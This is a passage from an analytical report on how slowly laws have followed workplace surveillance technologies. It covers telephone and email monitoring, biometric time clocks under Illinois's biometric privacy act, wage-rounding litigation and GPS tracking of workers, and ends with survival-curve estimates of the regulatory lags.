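| First state notice law (1998) | at least 92 | 1 to 11 |
| General federal notice rule (none by 2026) | at least 120 | at least 29 |
| **Email** | | |
| First state notice law (1998) | 8 to 18 | 1 to 11 |
| New York's notice law (in force 2022) | 32 to 42 | 25 to 35 |
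| General federal notice rule (none by 2026) | at least 36 | at least 29 |
| Federal limit on reading email on the employer's own system (none by 2026) | at least 36 | at least 29 |

For telephones, the use restriction came 30 years before the first notice law, although one would expect notice laws to come first. Congress passed the restriction to control wiretapping, and employers were a side issue. Email monitoring, which no older law restricted, has followed the expected order. Three states require notice, and no federal law restricts what employers may read on their own systems.

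As with the earlier technologies, the longest counts include decades when few workers were affected, here mostly telephone company staff.

The federal gap has remained in recent years. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, a 2023 Senate bill, would have required employers to disclose their monitoring, but it did not pass. In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board urged the board to treat intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal where it would discourage workers from organizing. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025.

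*As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that thousands of employers now track their staff's whereabouts, productivity and communications with tools that became widespread during the pandemic. The recent laws have come from the states. California's general privacy law already requires larger businesses to tell employees what kinds of personal information they collect, and in 2026 the state outlawed surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping* (2026). The House bill that died in 1994 contained a similar ban.

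## Which rules followed electronic timekeeping?

By the time electronic time clocks went on sale in 1979, American wage law had governed employers' records of working hours for four decades. But no law was already in place for clocks that identify workers by a fingerprint, hand or face. Illinois passed one in 2008, but workers hardly used it against employers until 2017, and in 2024 the legislature sharply cut the damages they could win.

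### From numbered keys to fingerprints

Willard Bundy, a jeweller in Auburn, New York, invented a time recorder in 1888. Each worker turned a numbered key in it, and the machine printed the number and the time on a paper tape. By 1889 the recorders were being made by a family company, which later became part of the group that turned into IBM. Clocks that stamped a card followed in the 1890s. A clerk still had to add up everyone's hours by hand.

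The Massachusetts company Kronos removed much of that work with a microprocessor-based clock, which it first delivered in 1979. But a worker could still use an absent friend's key or card to clock in for them. Biometric clocks prevent this by checking the worker's body. They are slightly older than microprocessor clocks. In the early 1970s, the Wall Street brokerage Shearson Hamill was already recording attendance with a machine that measured finger length.

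Biometric time clocks stayed rare for decades. In 2007 the American Management Association found that only 2 percent of companies used fingerprint scans, although its question was more about security than timekeeping. Newer timekeeping systems often run on a worker's own phone and can record location as well as time.

### What wage law requires of the records

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a federal minimum wage and required overtime pay. Checking either requires knowing the hours worked, so the act also makes employers keep records. The Department of Labor lets them use a time clock, a human timekeeper or the workers' own notes, as long as the records are complete and accurate. The act therefore neither requires a time clock nor limits its use. It came 49 years after the Bundys started production, but the gap doesn't mean much because the campaign behind the act was about pay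 and hours, not clocks.

The first big dispute over clock records reached the Supreme Court in 1946. The Mt. Clemens Pottery Company in Michigan counted time from the quarter hour after a worker punched in to the quarter hour before the worker punched out. Someone who punched in at 6:46 and out at 12:14, then in at 12:46 and out at 4:14, got credit for eight hours, which was 56 minutes less than the clock had recorded. The Court held that the company owed pay for walking to the workbench and preparing to start, and that workers could rely on reasonable estimates where an employer's records were poor. It did not treat every minute on the clock as work.

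Within six months of the ruling, unions and workers had filed more than 1,500 suits claiming nearly $6 billion. In May 1947, eleven months after the ruling, Congress passed the Portal-to-Portal Act, which eliminated most of those claims.

Rounding survived under a federal rule, first issued in 1961, that accepts recording times to the nearest five minutes, tenth of an hour or quarter hour. According to the rule's text, reproduced in eCFR's *Use of time clocks*, employers had done this for years and "presumably" it averages out. The Labor Department accepts rounding only if, over time, it does not leave employees underpaid for the hours they actually worked.

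### How rounding moves pay

In California, Home Depot rounded the total length of each shift to the nearest quarter hour, dropping up to seven extra minutes and rounding eight or more up to fifteen.

Suppose two people earn $20 an hour, or $30 for overtime, and work five shifts a week, 250 a year. One works 8 hours and 7 minutes each shift, and the other works 8 hours and 8 minutes.

| Actual shift | Paid shift | Time gained or lost in a year | Pay gained or lost in a year |
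| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 h 7 min | 8 h | 29 h 10 min lost | $875 lost |
| 8 h 8 min | 8 h 15 min | 29 h 10 min gained | $875 gained |

The second person works about four hours more over the year and is paid $1,875 more. Shifts vary, and if every number of minutes past the quarter hour is equally likely, the policy is neutral. Shifts that run one to seven minutes over lose a total of 28 minutes (1 + 2 + … + 7), and shifts that run eight to fourteen minutes over gain 28. But shift lengths aren't random. A manager who regularly sends staff home seven minutes after the quarter hour gets seven minutes of unpaid work from each of them.

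Home Depot's rounding of employees' time came close to neutral overall. *Camp v. Home Depot U.S.A., Inc.* (2022), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes an agreed sample of 13,387 hourly employees and about 4.3 million shifts. Rounding reduced paid time on 43.4 percent of shifts, by an average of 3.5 minutes, and increased it on others by an average of 3.6 minutes. Overall, the company paid the group for 5,656 more hours than it would have without rounding, or about 25 minutes per person. But one employee, Delmer Camp, lost a net 470 minutes, nearly eight hours' pay, over 1,240 shifts between 2015 and 2020.

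### California's courts turn against rounding

California's appeal courts at first followed the federal approach. In a 2012 case against See's Candy, one court allowed time rounding that was neutral as written and in its results, even though a third of the workers had lost a little.

The state's Supreme Court then undermined the reasoning in two rulings. In 2018 it refused to let Starbucks ignore a few minutes of unpaid work that an employee did after clocking out. The employee was owed $102.67 for 17 months, which the judges said could pay a utility bill or buy a week's groceries. In 2021 the court banned rounding of meal break times, noting that the employer's software had recorded exact times and then rounded them in an extra step.

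In October 2022, the California Court of Appeal reversed a judgment for Home Depot in Camp's case because the company knew exactly how many minutes Camp had worked and had not paid him for all of them. Home Depot argued that 6.25 hours is easier to read on a payslip than 6.1666. The court answered that nothing in California law puts simple arithmetic ahead of paying workers in full. It left open whether an employer that can't capture exact minutes may still round workers' time.

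The case for rounding work hours is that it is fair on average and familiar. NFIB, a small-business lobby group, points out in *Camp v. Home Depot concerns the lawfulness of neutral timekeeping* (2023) that federal law and nearly every state permit it. I think this argument is weak once the clock records exact minutes, because averaging no longer saves the clerical work that justified it. The rule allowing rounding looks like a clear example of what Bennett Moses calls a rule whose reason has disappeared.

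The California Supreme Court has not yet decided whether employers may use "neutral time-rounding practices" to calculate pay (California Supreme Court, 2026). It took the case in February 2023, and Horvitz & Levy's *The court’s docket still has some old undecided cases* (2026) listed it on September 8, 2026 as the oldest civil or non-capital criminal case still waiting for argument. Until the court rules, the Camp decision, which came 43 years after the first microprocessor clock, can persuade other California courts but does not bind them.

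### A bankrupt payment company and the Illinois act

Pay By Touch, a San Francisco company, let supermarket shoppers, including some in Illinois, pay by pressing a finger on a reader linked to their bank account. After it filed for bankruptcy in late 2007, Illinois legislators feared that its creditors might sell the fingerprints. Unlike a card number, a fingerprint cannot be replaced if it is stolen.

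The result was the Biometric Information Privacy Act of October 2008. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and scans of the hand or face, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). A company must tell people in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and get a signed release. It may not sell the data and must publish a schedule for destroying it. State and local governments are exempt, as they are under the federal lie detector law.

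The act is formally a use restriction, but for employees it works more like a notice rule. An employer may make signing the release a condition of employment, so a worker who doesn't want to give a fingerprint has to give up the job.

The act was unusual in letting anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue. They can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or their actual losses if those are higher. Even so, almost nobody sued for seven years. The first prominent suits, in 2015, concerned photo tagging by Facebook and Shutterfly. In 2017, lawyers turned to employers and filed dozens of suits over fingerprint and hand-scanning clocks. Many of those employers had apparently never asked workers for a signature.

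Courts still had to decide whether a person could sue without suffering harm beyond the violation itself. In December 2017, an Illinois appeals court ruled that they could not, in a case about a 14-year-old whose thumbprint the Six Flags amusement park had taken for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed that ruling in January 2019, in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*. Workers could then sue over time clocks without showing further harm, and hundreds more suits followed.

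### Seventeen billion dollars

In October 2022 a federal jury in Chicago found that the railroad BNSF had violated the act 45,600 times, once for each truck driver who had scanned a fingerprint at its yards. At $5,000 per violation, damages came to $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, and the parties settled for $75 million.

The jury had counted one violation per driver, but in February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a violation occurs at every scan. The plaintiff, Latrina Cothron, a manager at the White Castle hamburger chain, had scanned a finger to access her pay stubs and work computer. She said the company didn't ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the act passed. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees. At $1,000 a scan, that implies about 1,800 scans each.

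The majority said that judges could award less and invited the legislature to revisit the law. The legislature amended it within eighteen months, on August 2, 2024. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains that a company that repeatedly takes the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation. Based on White Castle's own headcount, its maximum damages would fall to $9.5 million for negligence or $47.5 million for intentional violations.

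Workers who had already sued argued that the old damages still applied to them. Federal district judges had agreed unanimously, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed three of those decisions in *Clay v. Union Pacific* and applied the limit to every case pending when the amendment took effect. McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses by Holding BIPA Damages Amendment* (2026) calls the ruling a victory for businesses facing "astronomical exposure". Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) says it also supports defendants who argue that a judge need not award the full statutory sum. A federal court's reading of state law does not bind Illinois courts, so the state Supreme Court could still disagree.

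Employers remain liable for up to $1,000 per person for negligent violations and $5,000 for intentional ones, according to Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*. A company with 200 staff and no signed forms risks up to $200,000 at the lower rate, far more than the forms would have cost.

### Europe requires the measuring and restricts the method

European law has pushed employers to record more in order to protect workers. The Spanish union CCOO sued Deutsche Bank's Spanish subsidiary, which logged whole days of absence but not the hours its staff worked. On May 14, 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that member states must require employers to set up an "objective, reliable and accessible" system for measuring each worker's daily hours. The judges reasoned that without one, neither workers nor inspectors could tell whether an employer was respecting the EU's limits on working time.

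This is a mandate, but like the 1893 law on train brakes, it protects the people it applies to. It doesn't require an electronic clock. It also doesn't bind private companies directly, so workers depend on national law. Spain's decree requiring daily records had taken effect two days before the ruling, and Germany's highest labour court held in 2022 that employers there already had to record working hours.

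Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, addressed the separate question of how employers measure time in the case of Serco Leisure. The company and associated trusts had used facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. In February 2024 the regulator ordered them to stop, finding that they had not shown why ID cards or fobs would be inadequate and had not offered staff a real alternative. It gave them three months to destroy any data they were not legally required to keep. An Illinois employer could have met its obligations with a signed consent form, but in Britain the imbalance of power between employer and worker made such consent hard to rely on.

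### On the books and in effect

Judging by the 2007 survey, the Illinois act probably came before biometric clocks were in common use. By that measure, the state's regulation did not lag behind the technology, but for nine years the law made almost no difference to people who clocked in by scanning a finger. The other rules on working time and biometric data show similar gaps.

| Law | Passed or in force | What gave it effect on timekeeping | Gap in years |
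| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU working time directive | 1993 | Court ruling that employers must measure daily hours (2019) | 26 |
| Illinois biometric act | 2008 | First wave of suits against employers (2017); *Rosenbach* (2019) | 9 to 11 |
| EU data protection regulation, kept in British law | 2018 | Order against Serco Leisure (2024) | 6 |

The dates in the third column are less certain than those in the second, because cautious employers may comply with a law before anyone enforces it. Some Illinois employers presumably collected signatures from 2008 onward, and they left no court record.

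The right to sue explains much of what eventually happened in Illinois. Texas has had a biometric law since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it, and the first suit, against Facebook's parent company, came in 2022. In Illinois, fixed damages gave private lawyers a reason to bring cases that a state official might never have reached. Those damages also produced the $17 billion estimate, and the legislature then reduced them in less time than workers had taken to start claiming them. Congress had followed the same course in 1947.

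Counting from the early 1970s, workers in Illinois waited about 35 years for a law on biometric clocks and about 45 years for one that employers had reason to fear. After more than 50 years, Congress has not passed a general limit on employers' use of biometric data.

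## Which rules followed GPS tracking of staff?

American trucking companies began buying satellite tracking in 1988. Twenty-nine years later, a federal rule required most interstate truck drivers to use a device that records their hours and approximate location. Congress has never set a general limit on employers tracking their staff. A few states have set limits, but most of these apply only to vehicles or only require employers to tell staff about the tracking.

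### From truck cabs to phones

Qualcomm launched a satellite messaging and tracking system called OmniTRACS in August 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Boost for QUALCOMM*, its first customer, the Wisconsin trucking firm Schneider National, ordered the system for all 5,000 of its trucks. The contract was worth more than $20 million, or at least $4,000 a truck. By 2003, Qualcomm had shipped nearly 480,000 units to businesses in 39 countries (Qualcomm, 2003).

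Accurate tracking became available to smaller businesses after May 2000, when the US government stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal. Typical errors fell from around 100 metres to 20 or less, small enough to tell which customer a van was visiting. GPS phones then let employers track workers who had no vehicle.

The American Management Association found in 2007 that 8 percent of companies tracked their vehicles by GPS and 3 percent tracked mobile phones. Its previous survey, reported by Government Technology, found 8 and 5 percent, respectively. More than half of the 304 companies in the 2007 survey had 500 or fewer staff, so the share among large employers may already have exceeded 10 percent. The 8 percent figure is the nearest on record and puts common use at about 2007, although GPS tracking was probably common in long-haul trucking well before then.

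Many more workers are tracked now. Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) describes a July 2024 survey of 1,273 American workers, and a later Equitable Growth brief (2026) reports that 27 percent of them said their location was monitored. Some workers won't know that their employer is tracking them, and others may wrongly assume it. The figure is not directly comparable with the 8 percent from 2007, which counts employers rather than workers.

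Tracking by phone can extend into workers' private time. GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, interviewed stakeholders about digital surveillance and notes that employers can install location software on workers' own phones. Researchers at Northeastern University examined nine workplace monitoring platforms and found that three could collect a worker's location at any time, even with the app running in the background.

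### California's car owners

*California Penal Code § 637.7* (1998) made it a misdemeanor to use an electronic tracking device to find out where a person is or goes, unless the vehicle's registered owner, lessor or lessee has consented. This exception removes most of the law's effect at work, because a company usually owns its trucks and can consent to tracking them without the driver's agreement.

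A pest control firm that owns twenty vans, for example, can put trackers in all of them by consenting on its own behalf. If a technician sometimes uses her own car for work, the firm needs her agreement to put a tracker in it, but nothing in the section stops the firm from making that agreement a condition of the job.

The law also may not cover phone apps, because it defines a tracking device as one "attached to a vehicle or other movable thing". CalChamber Alert's *GPS Tracking of Employees Raises Privacy, Penal Code Questions* (2016) warned employers that some time-clock apps track location without the worker realizing it, and that even a tracker in a company truck may track a driver who is off duty at lunch. The article was concerned that both could violate the state constitution's right to privacy, which also limits private employers' drug tests. That right gives the driver of a company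 truck a better argument than the 1998 law does.

A second California law, signed in 2022, lets employers track vehicles only during working hours and only where "strictly necessary" for the job, according to Tech.co's *California's New Fleet Tracking Laws Aim to Guard Driver Privacy*. But the bill dealt with digital licence plates and similar devices, and its limits on employers appear to apply only to those, so it probably does not restrict ordinary fleet trackers.

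### A month on Michael Cunningham's car

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and used it to follow him. The majority relied on the physical intrusion onto the car, while other justices were more concerned about how much long-term tracking reveals. The ruling gives most workers little help because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, and a company that puts a tracker in its own truck has not intruded on anyone else's property.

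It did matter to government employees, as Michael Cunningham's case showed. New York's labor department suspected Cunningham, one of its directors, of claiming pay for hours he had not worked. After he eluded an investigator who was following his car, the department referred the case to the state's inspector general. Investigators secretly attached a GPS device to his own car while it was parked near the office. The device, which they replaced twice, recorded every trip for a month, including evenings, weekends and a vacation in Massachusetts, and the department fired him.

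*Matter of Cunningham v New York State Dept. of Labor* (2013) held that the state did not need a warrant to track an employee's car by GPS. The New York Court of Appeals extended the reasoning of a 1987 US Supreme Court ruling that a public employer can search an employee's desk for evidence of misconduct without a warrant. Cunningham had to report when he arrived and left, so he could not expect the car's location to be private during the hours he claimed to be working.

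But the search still had to be reasonable, and the judges found that tracking him around the clock for a month was not. Investigators had removed a device from the car three times when it suited them, so they could also have removed one before his vacation. All the evidence used against him came from business hours, and a court would normally keep evidence from the lawful part of a search. The judges threw out all the GPS data anyway because the technology makes constant tracking so easy. Under the ruling, an employer that makes no reasonable effort to avoid tracking someone off duty cannot use any of the GPS data it collected.

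The court dismissed four of the eleven charges against Cunningham because they depended on the GPS data. The other seven stood, some of them supported by highway toll records, and the department could reconsider his punishment.

Judge Sheila Abdus-Salaam agreed with the result but would have required a warrant. She argued that the majority's reasoning would let a public employer hide a tracker in the bag or shoe of someone who walks to work. The majority answered that people expect more privacy in the location of their bodies than in the location of their cars. Neither opinion settled what happens when the employer hands out the tracker openly. Automotive Fleet described such a case some years earlier, in which New York education officials used location data against a supervisor named Halpin. The data came from a phone the department had issued to find its supervisors in the field.

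### Notice in New Jersey and Ontario

New Jersey's bill on tracking employees' vehicles first restricted tracking but was amended to require only notice, as the changes marked in the New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 2021, Chapter 449* (2022) show. The original bill would have made it a crime for an employer to track a worker's own vehicle, or to track a company vehicle without the worker's written consent. In October 2020 a committee replaced the consent requirement for company vehicles with written notice. In November another committee replaced the ban on tracking workers' own vehicles with the same notice requirement.

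The governor then sent the bill back with further changes, which the legislature accepted in January 2022. The changes replaced the criminal penalties with civil penalties of up to $1,000 for a first violation and $2,500 for each later one. They also narrowed the definition of a tracking device to a device meant for the "sole purpose" of tracking, which arguably excludes phones and any fleet system that also carries messages. State and local governments and bus companies are exempt. The law took effect on April 18, 2022.

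The employment lawyers Argento, Kenny and Soucy (2022) saw the New Jersey law as part of a steady advance in protecting employees' location privacy. The number of rules has grown, but an employer in New Jersey can still track a worker's own car after notifying the worker in writing.

Ontario's rule is broader and even less demanding. Since October 11, 2022, employers with 25 or more staff have needed a written policy stating whether they monitor workers electronically, how, in what circumstances and for what purposes. The Government of Ontario gives GPS in a delivery vehicle as an example of such monitoring. Unlike the vehicle laws, the rule also covers software on a worker's own computer or phone.

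The policy does not bind the employer to the purposes it lists. A firm could write that it uses GPS only to plan routes, then use the same data to fire a driver, without breaking the provincial employment standards law that contains the rule. Workers can complain to the labour ministry only if they don't receive a copy of the policy on time. The ministry cannot investigate a complaint that the policy is false or incomplete. Canada Employment & Human Rights Law (2026) confirmed in July 2026 that the rule still applied.

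### Truckers must carry a recorder

Since 1935, federal law has limited how long truck drivers can work, to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. Drivers recorded their hours on paper, and the records were easy to falsify. A driver who exceeded the daily driving limit, now 11 hours, could leave out the extra time.

The government first allowed automatic recorders as a substitute for paper in 1988, the year Schneider bought its trackers. In 1995 Congress told transport regulators to start considering "automated and tamperproof recording devices". The regulators proposed a mandate in 2000 and dropped it in 2003. A narrower rule in 2010 would have required recorders at an estimated 2,800 companies in its first year, all of which had often broken the limits on hours. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, sued. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit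 struck the rule down because regulators had ignored a legal duty to ensure that companies did not use the devices to harass drivers.

The association had won, but the next rule was much wider. In 2012 Congress ordered regulators to require electronic logging devices in most interstate trucks and buses. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration issued the rule in December 2015, and it affected about 3.5 million drivers.

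The electronic logging device connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. It also records the vehicle's location when the engine starts or stops, when the driver goes on or off duty, and every hour on the road. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) limits the precision of these locations to about one mile, or ten miles when the driver uses the truck for personal trips. Those limits apply to the data inspectors receive, but the company may run a more precise tracker of its own.

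After its defeat in 2011, the agency also added a restriction to the mandate that bars companies from using information from the device to push someone into driving while ill or exhausted, or beyond the legal hours. Devices that make sounds must let drivers silence them while they sleep in the cab. The restriction doesn't stop a company from using the same data to discipline a driver for a long lunch.

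The agency expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year, which it valued at about $579 million. The rule would cost about $1.85 billion a year, so its benefits exceeded its costs only because the agency also counted $2.46 billion in saved paperwork.

The truckers' association sued again and lost in October 2016. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held in *Owner-Operator Independent Dri v. TRAN* (2016) that the agency did not have to weigh costs and benefits, because Congress had left it no choice. The truckers also argued that Congress wanted a fully automatic device, while the agency's rule still let drivers enter some information by hand. The judges replied that only something like constant video or a body sensor could show whether a person in the sleeping berth was resting or doing paperwork, and that Congress had not meant to require that.

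The judges held that the mandate would be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment even if it was a search, a question they did not decide. They called it reasonable because trucking is a dangerous, heavily regulated industry and inspectors had long read the paper logs without a warrant, and they held that making the logs more reliable did not make the mandate unreasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 12, 2017 (Holland & Knight, 2017), and companies had to comply from December 18. Those that already had older recorders could keep them for two more years.

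### Why the mandate was national and the limits were not

The safety agency was changing how drivers recorded their hours, which the federal government had already regulated for 80 years. No federal agency has comparable authority over how employers in general track their staff, so a national limit would require a new law from Congress. The email monitoring bills suggest that such a law would be hard to pass.

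The mandate also had support from business. McGuireWoods (2015) reported that the American Trucking Associations, the main industry group, called the rule "historic", while owner-operators warned that it could harm them more than anything the agency had done before. Many fleets had already paid for the technology. FleetOwner's *Omnitracs passes two milestones* reported that one company's electronic hours log had 200,000 users before the rule existed. For those fleets, a mandate mostly raised costs for competitors who still used paper. No group of employers had a similar reason to want limits on tracking.

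The harm from false logs was also a stronger political argument than the harm from tracking. Regulators could estimate how many deaths false logs caused, whereas a worker may never know that her employer followed her home on a Saturday.

Where state limits conflict with the federal mandate, the mandate takes precedence. New Jersey's law expressly does not affect the federal trucking rules. The mandate took 22 years to go from the 1995 instruction to the compliance date, even with existing authority and the support of a large industry group.

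### The lag for limits and for the mandate

The table counts from Schneider's purchase in 1988 and from the 2007 survey. Ontario is missing because both dates are American.

| Binding rule | Years from first commercial use (1988) | Years from common use (about 2007) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Limits** | | |
| California's tracking-device law (1998) | 10 | rule came first |
| *Cunningham*, for New York public employers (2013) | 25 | 6 |
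| New Jersey's notice law (in force 2022) | 34 | 15 |
| General federal limit (none by 2026) | at least 38 | at least 19 |
| **Mandate** | | |
| Act of Congress (2012) | 24 | 5 |
| Logging-device rule in force for companies (2017) | 29 | 10 |

California's law restricting trackers came 10 years after their first commercial use. This is the shortest lag but also the most misleading, because the law barely applies to company vehicles. Connecticut's general notice law, from the same year, can also cover vehicle trackers.

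Counting from 2007 understates how long the trucking mandate took. If a tenth of large fleets had satellite tracking by the mid-1990s, which Qualcomm's sales make plausible, about 20 years passed before the rule bound employers.

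## How long are the lags when all cases are set side by side?

At least one state has limited employers' use of each of the six technologies in the case histories, counting telephone and email monitoring separately. The median gap between first commercial use and the first state law is about 20 years. Congress has limited only two of them, telephone monitoring after at least 62 years and lie detectors after 57. Employers have used each of the other four for at least 36 years without a national limit, so a simple average of the national lags would be misleading.

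### The lags in one table

In each cell, the number before the slash is the lag in years from first commercial use, and the number after it is the lag from common use. A plus sign marks a censored case. "Rule first" means the law came before common use.

| Technology | First use | Common use | First state limit | First national limit | First mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie detectors | 1931 | 1965–83 | 28 / rule first | 57 / 5–23 | 57+ / 5+ |
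| Drug tests | 1972–82 | 1982–85 | 5–15 / 2–5 | 44+ / 41+ | 3–13 / 0–3 |
| Telephone monitoring | by 1906 | 1987–97 | 92 / 1–11 | 62 / rule first | 120+ / 29+ |
| Email monitoring | 1980–90 | 1987–97 | 8–18 / 1–11 | 36+ / 29+ | 36+ / 29+ |
| Biometric time clocks | about 1973 | no date | 35 / rule first | 53+ / no date | 53+ / no date |
| GPS tracking | 1988 | about 2007 | 10 / rule first | 38+ / 19+ | 29 / 10 |

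Several cells depend on a judgement:

- Timekeeping appears only as biometric clocks, because wage law already covered the records that ordinary clocks produce.
- The state column counts state statutes, so San Francisco's 1985 ordinance on drug tests does not appear.
- The 92 years for telephones run to Connecticut's notice law. Some of the state laws that require everyone on a call to consent are probably older, so 92 is a ceiling.
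- The GPS mandate runs to 2017, when trucking companies had to comply, because the 2012 act gave orders only to regulators.
- The lie detector count in the mandate column stops in 1988, when Congress barred most private employers from requiring the test.

At the midpoint of each range, the state lags from first use are 10, 10, 13, 28, 35 and 92 years, and their median is 20.5. The next table shows how far the median moves when the starting dates change.

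| Starting dates | Median years to first state limit |
| --- | --- |
| Middle of every range | 20.5 |
| Earliest date in every range | 23 |
| Latest date in every range | 19 |
| Lie detectors from 1954 instead of 1931 | 11.5 |
| Telephone monitoring from 1950 instead of 1906 | 20.5 |

The uncertainty within the ranges has little effect on the median lag. The choice of starting date for the polygraph has a large effect, because its lag is above the median if counted from Keeler's bank in 1931 and below it if counted from wider business use in the 1950s. Moving the telephone's start by 44 years doesn't change the median, because its lag is the longest either way.

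The median state lag, measured from when the technology became common, is close to zero. Three of the six state laws came before that point, and the other three came within 11 years after it. If GPS tracking was already common by 1995, the median rises to about 3 years.

### Counting the cases with no rule yet

Political scientists who study how laws spread between states borrowed a long-established statistical method for handling unfinished cases. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) describes the best-known early example, a 1990 study of state lotteries. Its data ended in 1986, when 27 states had a lottery. The other 23 were censored, meaning their cases were still unfinished when the data ended, and 17 of them had adopted a lottery by 2013. Dropping those 23 states from the 1986 data would have made lotteries seem to spread faster than they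 did.

The national limits in the table pose the same problem. Averaging only the two completed lags gives about 60 years but ignores four of the six technologies. Treating those four as if Congress had acted in 2026 gives an average of 50 years, which is worse, since Congress has not acted.

The hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a rule arrives if none has yet, avoids both mistakes. If that chance is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of rules divided by the technology-years at risk. These are the total years that the technologies went without a rule, counted up to 2026 for those that still have none. The figures below again use the middle of each range.

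| Technology | Years to first state limit | Years to first national limit | Years to first mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie detectors | 28 | 57 | 57+ |
| Drug tests | 10 | 49+ | 8 |
| Telephone monitoring | 92 | 62 | 120+ |
| Email monitoring | 13 | 41+ | 41+ |
| Biometric time clocks | 35 | 53+ | 53+ |
| GPS tracking | 10 | 38+ | 29 |
| Technology-years at risk | 188 | 300 | 308 |
| Rules | 6 | 2 | 2 |
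| Rate per year | 3.2% | 0.67% | 0.65% |

Congress has set a national limit about once every 150 technology-years, while some state has set a first limit about once every 31. If we count from common use and leave out telephones and biometric clocks, the national rate is one limit in about 110 technology-years, or 0.9 percent a year.

The national rate from first use stays between 0.65 and 0.69 percent when the starting dates are changed within their ranges, but it would rise to 1.15 percent if the table counted the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The table leaves that law out because it exempts employers' own email systems.

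The national rate is also based on only two events. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.4 percent a year, which means a typical wait of anywhere from 30 years to more than 800. Mallinson and Jansa warn that early studies of how a law spreads sometimes rely on only 8 to 12 adoptions, and that a few more can change the results drastically.

### A survival curve by hand

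A survival curve shows the share of technologies that still have no rule after a given number of years, without assuming that rules arrive at a constant rate. The curve drops only when a technology gets a rule. The new share is the previous share multiplied by the fraction of technologies still at risk of getting a rule that did not get one at that point.

The curve for mandates first drops at year 8, when the railroad rule on drug tests arrives. Five of the six technologies at risk remain without a mandate, so the curve falls to 83 percent. At year 29 the trucking rule arrives. Four of the five technologies at risk remain without a mandate, so the curve falls to 67 percent (four-fifths of 83 percent).

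| Years since first use | No state limit | No mandate | No national limit | Technologies still at risk of a national limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 67% | 83% | 100% | 6 |
| 20 | 50% | 83% | 100% | 6 |
| 30 | 33% | 67% | 100% | 6 |
| 40 | 17% | 67% | 100% | 5 |
| 50 | 17% | 67% | 100% | 3 |
| 60 | 17% | 67% | 50% | 1 |

The mandate curve never reaches 50 percent, so mandates have no median lag. The two existing mandates took 8 and 29 years, and their average would leave out the four technologies that no American law requires employers in general to use.

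The national curve stays at 100 percent for 56 years, then drops to 50 percent at year 57, which is the median. The size of the drop mostly reflects how few cases are left, since only lie detectors and telephone monitoring are still at risk by then. If the lie detector clock starts in 1954, the first drop comes at year 34, when all six cases are at risk, and the share without a limit at year 60 is 83 percent instead of 50.

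The curve also fits a constant rate poorly, though not poorly enough to rule one out. At 0.67 percent a year, about 28 percent of technologies should have a national limit after 50 years, but none of the six had one by then. With a constant rate, that would happen by chance about one time in six.

Calendar years may matter more than a technology's age. Both national limits date from 1988 or earlier, and Congress has set no limit on any of the six technologies since, though 152 of the 300 technology-years fall after that date. State legislatures, by contrast, seem to have sped up. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 state laws from the 1950s onward and found that laws have spread faster since 2000, mostly those that no more than 20 states adopt. Before 2000, the strongest predictor of whether a state would copy a law was whether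 nearby states had it, but now it is whether the same party controls both states.

All these methods also assume that a rule will come eventually. Mallinson and Jansa describe an alternative, the cure model, which estimates the share of cases that will never have the event, such as patients who never relapse. A cure model would suit mandates well, since Congress has no obvious reason ever to order employers to read email, but six cases are too few to fit one.

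### Technologies the list leaves out

The six technologies were chosen because employers adopted them before most law addressed them and people later objected, so they are not a random sample. Political scientists have found a similar flaw in their research. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) studied interstate compacts, which are agreements between states, and concluded that research focused on policies that spread widely may overestimate the influence of neighbouring states and underestimate that of the number of earlier adopters.

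The selection of cases here biases the lag in both directions. Omitting technologies that legislators regulated early makes lags look too long, while omitting those that never became controversial makes them look too short, because most of those would be censored cases (still unregulated). For example, written honesty tests have had no federal limit in the 38 years since the lie detector law, which did not cover them.

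Italy has the clearest early law. Article 4 of its 1970 Workers' Statute banned employers from using technology to monitor what workers do (Dagnino, 2018, *Labor Impact of Technological Devices in Italy*). Employers could install equipment that made monitoring possible as a side effect, such as a security camera, but only for organizational, production or safety reasons. They also needed an agreement with workers' representatives or, failing that, official permission. They could not use information from forbidden monitoring in decisions about workers.

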